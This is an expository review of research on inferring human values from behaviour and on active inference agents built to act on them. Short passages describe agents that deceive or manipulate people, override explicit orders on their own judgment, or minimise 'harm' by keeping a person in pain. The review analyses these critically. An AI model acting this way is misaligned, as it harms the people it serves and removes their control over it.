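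They also argue that when an active inference agent behaves oddly, the cause must lie in its beliefs, preferences or other modelling assumptions, because it always chooses actions rationally. This makes faults easier to find for an engineer who can inspect those parts, but it makes it harder for an outside observer to infer both beliefs and preferences, since some combination of the two would make almost any mistake look rational.

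AI agents are easier to study than drivers or café customers in one way, because a researcher can run the same agent on the same task many times and change only the information it receives. This is like sending the tea lover out again with a correct map. She would then stop at the near café 95% of the time, and the learner would no longer need a prior to explain her first walk.

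## Can values be told apart from mistakes?

A correct map helps the tea lover because her mistake was about a fact, but people also make mistakes that correct information doesn't fix. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner with the wrong theory of the student's mistakes might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

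A learner can fail to tell values from mistakes in two ways. The values may be non-identifiable, meaning that several explanations fit the behaviour equally well and more data of the same kind can't separate them. The learner's model may also be misspecified, meaning that it excludes the true explanation, and more data can then increase its confidence in a false one.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

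Suppose a woman leaving her office can go straight home or stop in the park on the way, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of an immediate one. If we add 90 to her reward for entering the park and subtract 100 from her reward for leaving it one step later, the two changes cancel, because the later loss counts for 0.9 × 100 = 90 when she decides whether to enter. She behaves exactly as before, although the new reward function describes someone who is thrilled to arrive at the park and miserable to leave, rather than someone with no strong feelings about parks.

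Ng, Harada and Russell described this trick, called potential shaping, in 1999. It assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

$$R_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = R_{\text{old}}(s,a,s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\Phi(s')$$

In the example, Φ is 100 in the park and 0 elsewhere. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank every policy in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or shifting reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward.

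This ambiguity becomes harmful only when circumstances change, because until then a robot that maximises either reward function will choose the same route. For example, if the robot weights a later reward by 0.95 instead of 0.9, the second reward function makes the park worth 5 points less than before (90 − 95 = −5), and the robot may start avoiding it.

A change in the surroundings can do even more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with slippery ground, where someone who steps right is equally likely to go straight right or to slide diagonally up or down. A reward of 1 for each result averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Nobody could distinguish these reward functions by watching behaviour on slippery ground, but on dry ground, where every step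 goes straight, the first favours stepping right and the second punishes it.

Watching people in several environments reduces this kind of ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Observing the same person on dry ground would show which reward function to keep. But this assumes that the learner has an accurate model of how the person's wants lead to actions.

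### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. In their model, a person's behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A learner has to infer both parts from the behaviour alone. The table shows three explanations for why a woman always walks to the far café for coffee.

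| Her planner | Her reward | How a robot should help |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | She likes coffee | Bring her coffee |
| Picks the worst option | She dislikes coffee just as strongly | Keep coffee away from her |
| Goes to the far café whatever she wants | Nothing matters to her | Anything will do |

All three predict her walks perfectly. If planner *p* and reward *R* produce her behaviour, then so do −*p* and −*R*, because the two reversals cancel. Another pair implies that she never makes mistakes, so if she burns dinner, she wanted to burn it. Its planner always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward is 1 for whatever she actually does.

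Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more behaviour can't help. Even then, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. They also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the learner then does, its loss under some reward function it can't rule out is at least half the worst possible loss.

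### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

Scientists face a similar problem all the time, since endless theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The theory that a coffee drinker chooses the worst option every time seems needlessly odd. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that preferring simple theories doesn't solve the problem.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour. A program for the pair in which she wants nothing needs to contain only the behaviour and a short instruction to ignore the reward, so that pair is close to the simplest possible. The pair in which she never makes mistakes is also close to the simplest possible.

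The shortest program for her behaviour may well contain her love of coffee and her actual habits of thought. The pair with no wants can use that whole program as its planner, so it doesn't need a huge list of everything she would ever do. Choosing the simplest description can find the right description of how she works, but it doesn't identify which part is what she wants.

The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward are short. It also treats two pairs as equally simple if their lengths differ by no more than a small constant, but that constant could matter to a Bayesian learner. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If the two minus signs add ten bits in total, the learner would favour the coffee lover over the perverse coffee hater by about 1,000 to 1. So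 the result shows that simplicity alone doesn't guarantee that the shorter hypothesis is true, but not that the two are equally probable.

The pair with no wants is harder to dismiss, though the argument for it rests on a conjecture that seems plausible but that nobody has proved. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a description people would accept as reasonable must be much longer than a description of the behaviour alone, because it has to say which acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to separate this effect from how much they really value chocolate. If such details took 1,000 extra bits, a simplicity prior would overwhelmingly favour the pair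 with no wants.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a measure which also counts running time still allows the pair with no wants. An assumption about the planner does help, such as that people usually do fairly well at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because no observation of behaviour could establish it. Every method in the earlier sections already makes one by assuming noisy rationality or something close to it. Their conclusions about values therefore depend on an assumption that can't be checked against the data, though this doesn't refute the methods.

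### Becoming sure of something false

Suppose a woman prefers tea, knows which café sells it, and used to work next to the far café. Out of habit, she still goes to the far one 60% of the time and drinks coffee. The learner does not model habits. As before, it uses β = 1 and has only two hypotheses, a coffee lover who would go to the far café 73% of the time and a tea lover who would go 5% of the time.

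Both hypotheses are false, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other. The coffee lover's 73% is much closer to 60% than the tea lover's 5% is. After 20 visits, 12 of them to the far café, the learner's odds that she prefers coffee are about seven billion to one.

In general, if the choices are independent, the posterior comes to favour whichever hypothesis makes the closest predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of behaviour, *P*\*:

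$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} \;\longrightarrow\; D_{KL}\big[P^*\,\|\,P_{h_2}\big] - D_{KL}\big[P^*\,\|\,P_{h_1}\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of choices. In this example the right-hand side is 1.14 nats per visit, so each visit multiplies the odds by about three. The formula holds even if both hypotheses are poor.

An engineer who noticed that 60% isn't 73% could let the learner estimate β as well, but this would only slow the error down. A coffee lover with β = 0.4 would go to the far café about 60% of the time, while no tea lover in this model would go more than half the time. After 500 visits, the learner's odds that she loves coffee would be more than 20,000 to one, and no check of the model against her café visits would reveal a problem.

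*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested how much harm such errors do, using simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control. A learner that assumed a biased person was merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

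### Which errors are tolerable?

In 2022, Skalse and Abate studied which wrong assumptions about people a learner can make and still be guaranteed to find a good enough reward function, given unlimited data. They used two standards for "good enough". The weaker one requires the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones.

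| What the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None; it can fail even when the assumption is true |
| Noisy rationality | Any, as long as people choose the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| People trade reward against keeping their choices varied | No simple description | A wrong weight on variety only |

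Noisy rationality does much better than perfect rationality, which is reassuring because researchers use the noisy version widely. Things went wrong with the habitual coffee drinker because she breaks the condition in the middle column. She went to the far café more often, even though the near one was better for her.

Even when the condition holds, the learner can identify her best choice and still get her preferences wrong. Suppose her habit weakens and she goes to the near café 60% of the time. A learner with β = 1 that can give the drinks any value will correctly conclude that the near café is her best choice. But it also accounts for the longer walk to the far café, which lowers that café's value to her by 1 point. She chooses the near café less often than this difference alone would predict, so the learner infers that she likes coffee 0.6 points more than tea. She actually likes tea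 2 points more, so a learner that could bring a drink to her desk would bring the wrong one.

The table also assumes that the learner knows how strongly people discount the future and how their actions change the world. Skalse and Abate's later analysis measures the error in the inferred reward function when the learner is wrong about either. The error is a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two of them rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are almost unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or the effects of actions, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This is worrying because published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

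These are worst-case results, and the worst cases can be unlikely. In the park example, mistaking a discount of 0.9 for 0.901 changes the value of entering the park by 5 points only if the hidden rewards are about 4,500 for arriving and −5,000 for leaving. A sensible prior would make such rewards very improbable. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break their guarantee, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance might restore it, provided the true one isn't excluded. The results are a good reason to check a learned reward function before trusting it, but they don't show that learners usually fail. Chan and colleagues' simulations are more direct evidence that ordinary biases cause problems for learners.

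### Predicting behaviour without knowing the values

Perhaps a learner could avoid the problem by only predicting what someone would choose, without deciding which choices were mistakes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can predict this way about AI systems, rather than people. It makes the observer's task easier by assuming that the system always picks the option it predicts will be best, that it has an exact model of what its choices lead to in familiar settings, and that the observer can see how well each choice turned out by the system's own standard.

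In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Among familiar patients, 40% already had that blood pressure. Treatment B worked for all of these patients and treatment A worked for half, so it seems obvious that the AI will choose B.

But the observer can't be sure of this. The other 60% of familiar patients had a different blood pressure, and may differ in hidden ways from those who had this level naturally. Nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI might believe that B would work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. Its preference for B over A could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and every value in that range fits everything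 the AI has done so far.

The range narrows if the new conditions were common in the old setting, or if the observer has also watched the system in other settings where it knew the effects of its choices. It widens if the observer can't see the system's real goal. If the observer sees only a health marker that, when it looks good, matches the goal at least 90% of the time, the range grows to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no known link between the marker and the goal, the range is −1 to 1, and the observer learns nothing from past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer also can't rule out any decision when the system learns that some part of its world has changed but nobody specifies how.

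People are harder to predict than this medical AI because they make mistakes and nobody can observe their utility. Even a learner that gives up on inferring values will therefore need assumptions about them in unfamiliar situations, where a powerful AI system would most need guidance.

### Learning biases from examples

Because people have many biases, it seems natural to learn these from data along with their values. Shah and colleagues tried this in simulated mazes with 12 kinds of demonstrator. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged risks. Half of the 12 kinds also acted with some randomness. The researchers trained a neural network to model how the demonstrators planned, then used it to infer their rewards. They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward an agent could collect by pursuing the inferred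 rewards.

| How the learner modelled the demonstrator's planning | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was perfect | 67.0 |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7 |
| Learned it, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4 |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learned it with neither kind of help | 2.6 |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With no assumption to separate planner from reward, the learner inferred rewards that were almost useless, but it still predicted behaviour very well. When the walls of the maze changed, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. Anyone choosing between these learners by their predictions would have picked the one that inferred the demonstrator's rewards least accurately.

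Shah and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about the other results, because neural networks plan imprecisely. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. They conclude that imprecise planning lowers performance much more than learning biases improves it. Their full results are more favorable to learning. The exact algorithm scored only 8.7% on a demonstrator that was merely noisy, and it averaged 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators, well below the learned planners. Still, all the demonstrators were simulated, and each used the same planning method in every maze, whereas real people may be patient with money and impulsive with food.

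### Asking questions and combining evidence

A learner can also ask the habitual coffee drinker to choose. If it offers her both drinks at her desk, her old walking routine no longer affects her choice, and she will probably pick tea. The active learning methods described earlier select such tests by how much information each is expected to provide.

However, the learner uses its own model to calculate how much information a question should provide. At seven billion to one in favour of coffee, it expects to learn almost nothing about her taste from offering her a drink, so it has no reason to ask. Even if someone makes it ask, its model limits how much her answer counts. With β = 1, each choice of tea at her desk provides 2 nats of evidence against coffee, while the 20 café visits provide 22.7 nats in favour. She would have to choose tea twelve times in a row before the learner favoured tea.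 Questions therefore work best early, or when the learner reserves some probability for explanations its model leaves out. Bajgar and colleagues' guarantee for active learning doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people are noisily rational with a known β.

Using several kinds of feedback helps if they go wrong in different ways. Her habit affects where she walks, but probably not what she writes on an order form. This remedy has less evidence behind it than its popularity might suggest. Skalse and Abate recommend combining behaviour with other data but don't test the idea. The best support comes from an experiment by Shah and colleagues. Telling the learner the true rewards for some tasks raised its score from 2.6% to 89.5%, without assuming that demonstrators were nearly rational. But the learner needed 7,000 tasks with known rewards to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. With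 real people, somebody would already have to know the rewards for those 7,000 tasks.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to spoken answers, since speaking is behaviour. A person who always picked the worst option would also give the wrong answer when asked. We take people at their word because we assume they usually try to tell us what they want, which is another normative assumption.

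### Deciding what counts as a mistake

The remaining remedy is to write such assumptions down. A designer might specify that people underestimate how long tasks take, so that the learner attributes the student's late nights to bad planning. Chan and colleagues found that this can help even if the details are wrong. A learner given the correct type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

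They also found that a biased person can reveal more about their values than a rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. In one example, a rational driver stays behind a slower car whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, so the learner can infer her preference from her mistake. Across 20 small random environments, seven of the eight types of irrationality they tested had some setting that made rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. However, the learner in those tests knew exactly how the simulated person was biased.

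People seem to share many assumptions about what counts as a mistake, or they couldn't understand one another as well as they do. But Armstrong and Mindermann point to research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and to experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A list of human errors will therefore reflect the views of whoever writes it.

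Looking inside the decision-maker might settle some of these disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. These motives are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether she used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances. This works only if the engineer knows what each variable in the program stands for, and neuroscientists can't yet read a human brain that way.

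## How would an agent act on the values it has inferred?

A machine that infers a person's motives from her behaviour could use them to help her or to take her money, so its knowledge alone doesn't determine how it acts. An active inference agent's actions also depend on its own preference prior, so a designer who wants it to help people has to make their preferences part of that prior.

In 2024, Da Costa and colleagues proposed an agent that learns other agents' world models and acts to fulfil the preferences those models contain. Their proposal, revised in 2025, is the fullest plan for acting on inferred values, but nobody has built such an agent. It would need to represent agents whose models differ in structure from its own, and Da Costa and colleagues say researchers still have to develop this ability.

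### Well-being as model evidence

The proposed agent models people as part of its environment, with their own senses, actions and internal states. It infers a person's world model from her behaviour, much as the learners described earlier infer beliefs and desires together. Unless she is built like the agent, it also has to learn which variables her model contains, which is a structure learning problem.

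The agent then needs a measure of how well she is doing. Da Costa and colleagues define it as

$$\text{well-being}(t) = \ln P(d_t) = -\,\text{harm}(t)$$

Here *P* is the person's own generative model and *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is the data she has at time *t*. Her well-being is the log evidence for her model, and harm is the negative of that, which is surprise. An agent is aligned with her when it has high evidence under her model, meaning that it behaves as she thinks things should.

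Suppose a woman expects tea at breakfast with probability 0.9 and coffee with probability 0.1. If an assistant brings her tea, her harm is −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats. If it brings coffee, her harm is 2.30 nats. An assistant that has learned her model will bring tea.

Da Costa and colleagues point out two gaps in this account. First, a rock at rest behaves exactly as she expects, so it counts as aligned with her, although it does nothing for her. Second, an agent can understand her model without being benevolent toward her. A competitor could use the same understanding to manipulate or deceive her. The agent's curiosity about her, which follows from its drive to reduce uncertainty, could likewise be used to help her or to manipulate her. A benevolent agent might also deceive her if a white lie would raise her well-being.

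### The First Law as a score for plans

To get from alignment to help, Da Costa and colleagues turn to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. They use the laws as an illustration and don't recommend them as a solution. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. In their version, the agent scores each action *a* by its expected free energy, but leaves out everything except one person's harm, *h*:

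$$G(a) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[P(h \mid a,d)\,\|\,P(h \mid d)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(h \mid a,d)}\big[-\ln P(o \mid h,d)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

In this formula, *d* is the agent's own data and *o* is what it will observe. The risk compares the harm the agent predicts, *P*(*h* | *a*, *d*), with a preferred distribution, *P*(*h* | *d*). The ambiguity is high when the agent would learn little from its observations about how she is doing, so it has a reason to ask her.

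The agent's concern for her comes entirely from the preferred distribution. Da Costa and colleagues suggest one in which probability falls exponentially as harm rises. If probability rose with harm instead, an agent with the same understanding of her would try to harm her. The agent learns her world model from evidence, but a designer has to choose the preferred distribution.

The exponential curve also brings back the problem of the heating controller that passed up certain success. Suppose the agent can observe her harm directly and measures it in whole nats, and each extra nat makes an outcome *e* times less probable under the preferred distribution. Zero harm then has a preferred probability of 0.63. A plan that is certain to leave her unharmed has a risk of 0.46 nats, while a plan that harms her 37% of the time, with the amounts of harm distributed as the preferred distribution specifies,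 has zero risk. As with the controller, a sharper preference would reduce the problem but not remove it. Da Costa and colleagues say that expected free energy promotes cautious behaviour, but most people would want a cautious robot to favour the plan that is certain to leave her unharmed.

Their agent would also look only as far ahead as it thinks the person does, because it uses her model of the world to predict harm to her. This could be a mistake with a child, or with anyone who can't foresee something that will matter to them when it happens. Da Costa and colleagues expect the problem to shrink when the agent serves several people, because it would then plan as far ahead as the most far-sighted of them.

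### From one person to many, and from one law to three

For *n* people, the agent needs a preferred distribution over all their harms together. The simplest choice treats everyone equally and independently by multiplying *n* identical distributions. If each is exponential, the logarithm of the product depends only on the total harm. The utility part of the score is then the same whether one person suffers 10 nats or ten people suffer 1 nat each. A distribution that fell faster than exponentially would give priority to whoever was worst off. Da Costa and colleagues call the choice of distribution a complex ethical and societal question and leave it open.

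Adding up nats across people raises another difficulty. Suppose a second woman expects tea with probability 0.99, so that coffee would cause her 4.61 nats of harm, and only one cup of tea is left. The total harm is 2.31 nats if she gets the tea and 4.71 nats if the first woman does. The agent will therefore give the tea to the woman with the firmer expectation, whether or not she would enjoy it more.

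The Second Law requires robots to obey orders and the Third requires them to protect themselves, in each case unless an earlier law forbids it. Da Costa and colleagues hope that an agent would learn both laws from the First. They put the other variables back into the agent's model with flat preferences, so that at first it has no preference about whether it obeys or survives. It then finds that disobedience causes harm, because people expect robots to carry out their orders. If someone expects obedience with probability 0.95, disobeying causes her 3.00 nats of harm and obeying causes 0.05. The agent also finds that it can't reduce anyone's harm after it has been destroyed. It should therefore come to prefer obeying and surviving, as long as neither conflicts with the First Law. It would still override an explicit order if it judged that this would leave the person better off.

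A good planner would obey in most cases anyway, since it could predict the harm of disobeying. The learned preferences are harder to rely on. Da Costa and colleagues say the agent would learn the preferences that most promote other people's well-being, because it learns by maximising model evidence. But agents that learned this way on the frozen lake came to prefer whatever they had met most often, including the hole. A robot that happened to spend its first months ignoring orders might learn to prefer ignoring them.

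### The woman who expects pain

The definition of harm works for the tea because the woman both expects tea and wants it. Suppose another woman has a chronic illness and wakes in pain nine mornings out of ten, so her model gives pain a probability of 0.9. The same arithmetic gives 0.11 nats of harm for a painful morning and 2.30 for a morning without pain.

By this definition, relief harms her. Her harm averages 0.33 nats a morning, and an agent could cut it to 0.11 by keeping her in pain every morning. If it also persuaded her to expect pain with probability 0.99, her harm would fall to 0.01. The Second Law has the same weakness. A patient who expects staff to ignore her four times out of five suffers 1.61 nats when a robot answers her call and 0.22 nats when it doesn't.

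One could reply that 0.9 is her forecast of pain, not her preference. Many active inference models separate the two, as with the heating controller that predicts a cold room but prefers a warm one. If her preference prior gives pain a probability of 0.01, and we measure harm against that prior, a painful morning scores 4.61 nats and a pain-free one scores 0.01, which correctly ranks the painful morning as more harmful.

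But this gives up the proposal's main attraction. Da Costa and colleagues argue that an agent which learns someone's world model learns how to be aligned with them, since in active inference "expectations are preferences". If expectations and preferences can differ, the agent has to learn her preferences separately, and it can't do that from a record of her mornings. Her actions might reveal them, but they are ambiguous in the same way as the walk to the far café. If she has stopped taking her tablets, she may no longer mind the pain, or she may have decided the tablets don't work.

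A better defence of the definition is that people have several kinds of expectation. *Playfulness and the meaningful life* (Kiverstein and Miller, 2023), which Da Costa and colleagues cite for their definition, describes an organism's preferences as expectations about the states it must keep returning to in order to survive, such as warmth, food and security. The organism is confident and optimistic about these expectations, so they withstand a good deal of contrary evidence. On this account, the woman forecasts pain but also has a much deeper expectation of a healthy body, which every painful morning violates, however well she predicted the pain.

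Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, had already worked out part of the mathematics. They define an emotion's valence, or how good or bad it feels, as the rate at which free energy is falling. Relief comes when free energy stops rising and begins to fall. They calculate valence separately for each level of a person's model, so one sensation can be good at one level and bad at another. When the pain lifts, free energy would rise at the level that predicted a painful morning and fall at the level that predicts a healthy body.

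They also explain why expectations and needs usually agree. A rabbit that expected to visit foxes would not live long enough to have many offspring. This explains well why animals expect a safe body temperature, but it is less useful for expectations that a person acquires during her life, because natural selection had no chance to remove them.

Kiverstein and Miller also argue that people feel good when they reduce error faster than expected, and that a good life is not simply one with little surprise. People at play, for example, create surprises for themselves and then resolve them, and some people pay to be frightened by horror films. *How mood tunes prediction* similarly links a person's sense of how things are going with how they expect free energy to change. The most recent of these accounts, Mauro's *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* (2026),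 describes well-being as a range that an organism actively maintains, not a single fixed quantity.

This account is plausible as psychology, and it gives the right answer for the woman in pain. But it differs from the definition Da Costa and colleagues use, which is a single number, the current log evidence for the whole model. An agent that followed the richer account would have to work out which of the woman's expectations were the deep ones, and this could be hard. Kiverstein and Miller themselves describe people with depression who "no longer expect to achieve the outcomes they desire" and so remain in bad relationships or dull jobs. These people don't expect what they want, so an agent that saw only what they did and predicted could easily conclude that they liked their jobs.

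### Predicting a partner and giving weight to one

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) used the iterated prisoner's dilemma to test whether accurately modelling others, including their preferences, is enough to make an agent behave considerately. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate, and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

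Each agent scores its possible actions by

$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

The two terms on the right are the points the agent expects for itself and for its partner, with their signs reversed because lower scores are better. The weight λ runs from 0, where the agent considers only its own points, to 1, where it considers only its partner's. Albarracin and colleagues call λ empathy, but make clear that they mean only this weight, not shared feeling.

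Some of the agents also learned about their partners. Each kept many candidate descriptions of its partner, which differed in how cooperative the partner was, how much it returned favours, how consistently it acted and what λ it had. After every round, the agent used Bayes' rule to give more weight to the descriptions that had predicted the partner's move. Each pairing played 25 runs of 100 rounds, and the agents planned only one round ahead.

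| First agent | Second agent | Both cooperated | Both defected | First agent's points per round minus the second's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, doesn't learn | The same | 0% | 100% | – |
| λ = 0, learns | The same | 0% | 96% | – |
| λ = 0.6, learns | The same | 95% | 0% | – |
| λ = 0.6, learns | λ = 0, doesn't learn | – | – | −4.99 |
| λ = 0.6, learns | λ = 0, learns | – | – | −4.99 |

Agents that learned about their partner but gave the partner no weight did not cooperate. With the same learning method and a weight of λ = 0.6, agents cooperated in nearly every round. However, against a selfish partner, the agent with λ = 0.6 lost by almost the largest margin the game allows.

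We can derive most of this from the payoffs. If an agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating costs it 1 + *p* points and gains its partner 4 − *p*. After weighting these by 1 − λ and λ, the advantage of cooperating is

$$5\lambda - 1 - p$$

When λ is 0, this advantage is at least one point below zero for every value of *p*, so nothing the agent could learn about its partner's next move would give it a reason to cooperate. When λ is 0.6, the advantage is between 1 and 2 points. With the researchers' usual amount of randomness, two agents with a λ of 0.6 that trusted each other would both cooperate in about 96% of rounds, close to the 95% in the experiment. The agents' behavior is therefore not surprising, and the experiment works best as a clear demonstration that predicting and caring are separate parts of an agent.

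The formula also implies, oddly, that an agent with λ = 0.3 would cooperate with a partner it was certain would defect but not with one it was certain would cooperate. Cooperating requires a λ above 0.2 in the first case and above 0.4 in the second, because defecting against a cooperator is more profitable and so takes more concern to resist.

Learning had a small effect near the boundary. Against a partner with λ = 0.7, it raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% for an agent with λ = 0.4, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% for an agent with λ = 0.2.

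### What the experiment leaves out

These agents contain preference priors, but the part of the program that chooses their actions doesn't use them and instead calculates payoffs directly from the rules of the game. Each agent also knows from the start what every outcome is worth to its partner, so it only has to infer how the partner behaves. The experiment therefore skips inferring what would be good for someone else, which is the difficult step in the example of the woman in pain.

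Albarracin and colleagues also set λ by hand and kept it fixed. They say their model can show what concern for others does, but not where it comes from. The First Law agent has the same gap, since its designer supplies the preference for low harm. Albarracin and colleagues add that any agent that separates its predictions from the weight it gives its partner should show the same split, whether or not it uses active inference. In their view, active inference contributes a single unit in which an agent can trade off its own outcomes, its partner's outcomes and the value of information.

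An agent with a fixed level of concern for its partner can be exploited. In a further test, an agent with λ = 0.6 played against simple fixed strategies and cooperated in 97% to 100% of rounds whatever its partner did. Against a partner that always defected, it earned nothing while the partner earned 5 points a round. It kept cooperating even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly, with a Brier score (the average squared error of its probability forecasts) of 0.001.

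How much this matters depends on whose points the agent is losing. If a household robot always gives way to its owner, it loses only its own points, which no one needs it to have. But if it negotiates rent for its owner, it could give the owner's money to any landlord who asks. The First Law agent for many people has the same problem, because it gives a swindler's well-being as much weight as the victim's.

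An observer would also find it hard to tell from these games how an agent regarded its partner. Albarracin and colleagues gave some agents a negative weight, so that they valued their partners' losses. Pairs of these spiteful agents both defected in 100% of rounds, compared with 99.9% for pairs of selfish agents, which were indifferent to their partners' outcomes. The two kinds of agent behaved almost identically because defecting was the most harm an agent could do in the game.

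As a remedy, Albarracin and colleagues propose letting λ rise or fall with the λ the agent infers in its partner, but they have not included this in the model. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built a related agent that infers what kind of agent its partner is and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. In simulated evolution, this led cooperation to emerge. Da Costa and colleagues object that the agent can only sort its partners into a fixed set of types. Making cooperation depend on similarity is also worrying for an artificial agent that is supposed to serve people, because people may not be much like it.

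### Cooperation without concern

An agent can also cooperate because it expects to gain. Albarracin and colleagues let some agents with λ = 0.3 plan further ahead against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its partner's last move. The agents cooperated 47% of the time when they planned one round ahead and 94.7% when they planned two, and their average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93 points. When agents played partners with the same λ, mutual cooperation fell slightly, from 19.5% with one round of planning to 14.1% with three, because those partners hardly responded to each other's moves.

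Judging by the payoffs, a completely selfish agent would also cooperate with tit-for-tat. If it looks two rounds ahead, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. It therefore cooperates now and plans to defect next time. But it repeats this calculation every round, so it keeps cooperating and would defect only in the last round, if it knew which round that was. Until then, its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of an agent that cares about its partner, so a long record of cooperation is weak evidence that an agent gives any weight to others.

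In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) put two active inference agents in opposite corners of a 3 × 3 grid and gave each the goal of reaching the other's corner. The shortest route for both runs through the centre, and agents that collide there are stuck for good. When neither agent modelled the other, they collided. When one had theory of mind, it inferred that the other would take the centre and went around.

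The agent keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from its estimate of its partner's beliefs, so it can plan around a partner who knows less than it does or is wrong. It first predicts what the partner is likely to do, given the partner's beliefs and goals. For each likely action, it updates its own beliefs, compares its possible moves, and predicts what each agent would then see. It repeats this for each further step, then chooses the move that scores best across the partner's likely actions.

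In a second task, both agents knew about one apple and were equally far from it. Without theory of mind, both went for that apple and only one could eat it. With theory of mind, one agent searched elsewhere and found another apple, so both ate. Pitliya and colleagues describe these results as better cooperation, and in both tasks the two agents together did better with theory of mind.

But neither task required concern for anyone else. Pitliya and colleagues gave the agents no explicit preference against collisions. The agent still had a reason to avoid one, because a collision would have kept it from reaching its own corner. In the other task, it looked for a second apple because it was likely to lose the race for the first. These experiments show that modelling a partner helps agents coordinate when their interests are compatible. The prisoner's dilemma tests how they act when their interests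 conflict.

Most earlier work also avoided the conflict. Pitliya and colleagues describe agents that assume they share a goal and must infer which one, and others that exchange information directly but need models with the same structure. One exception is a navigation method by Matsumura and colleagues, in which a robot simulates the situation from another robot's position and can choose movements that lower the other's expected free energy. The robot therefore takes the other's outcomes into account, but the method relies on a model of movement specific to navigation.

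### Free-energy equilibria

Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not need to understand one another to be aligned. Gut bacteria, for example, are mostly aligned with their human host, and presumably have no theory of mind. This suggests designing the conditions in which agents interact instead of giving each agent a model of all the others.

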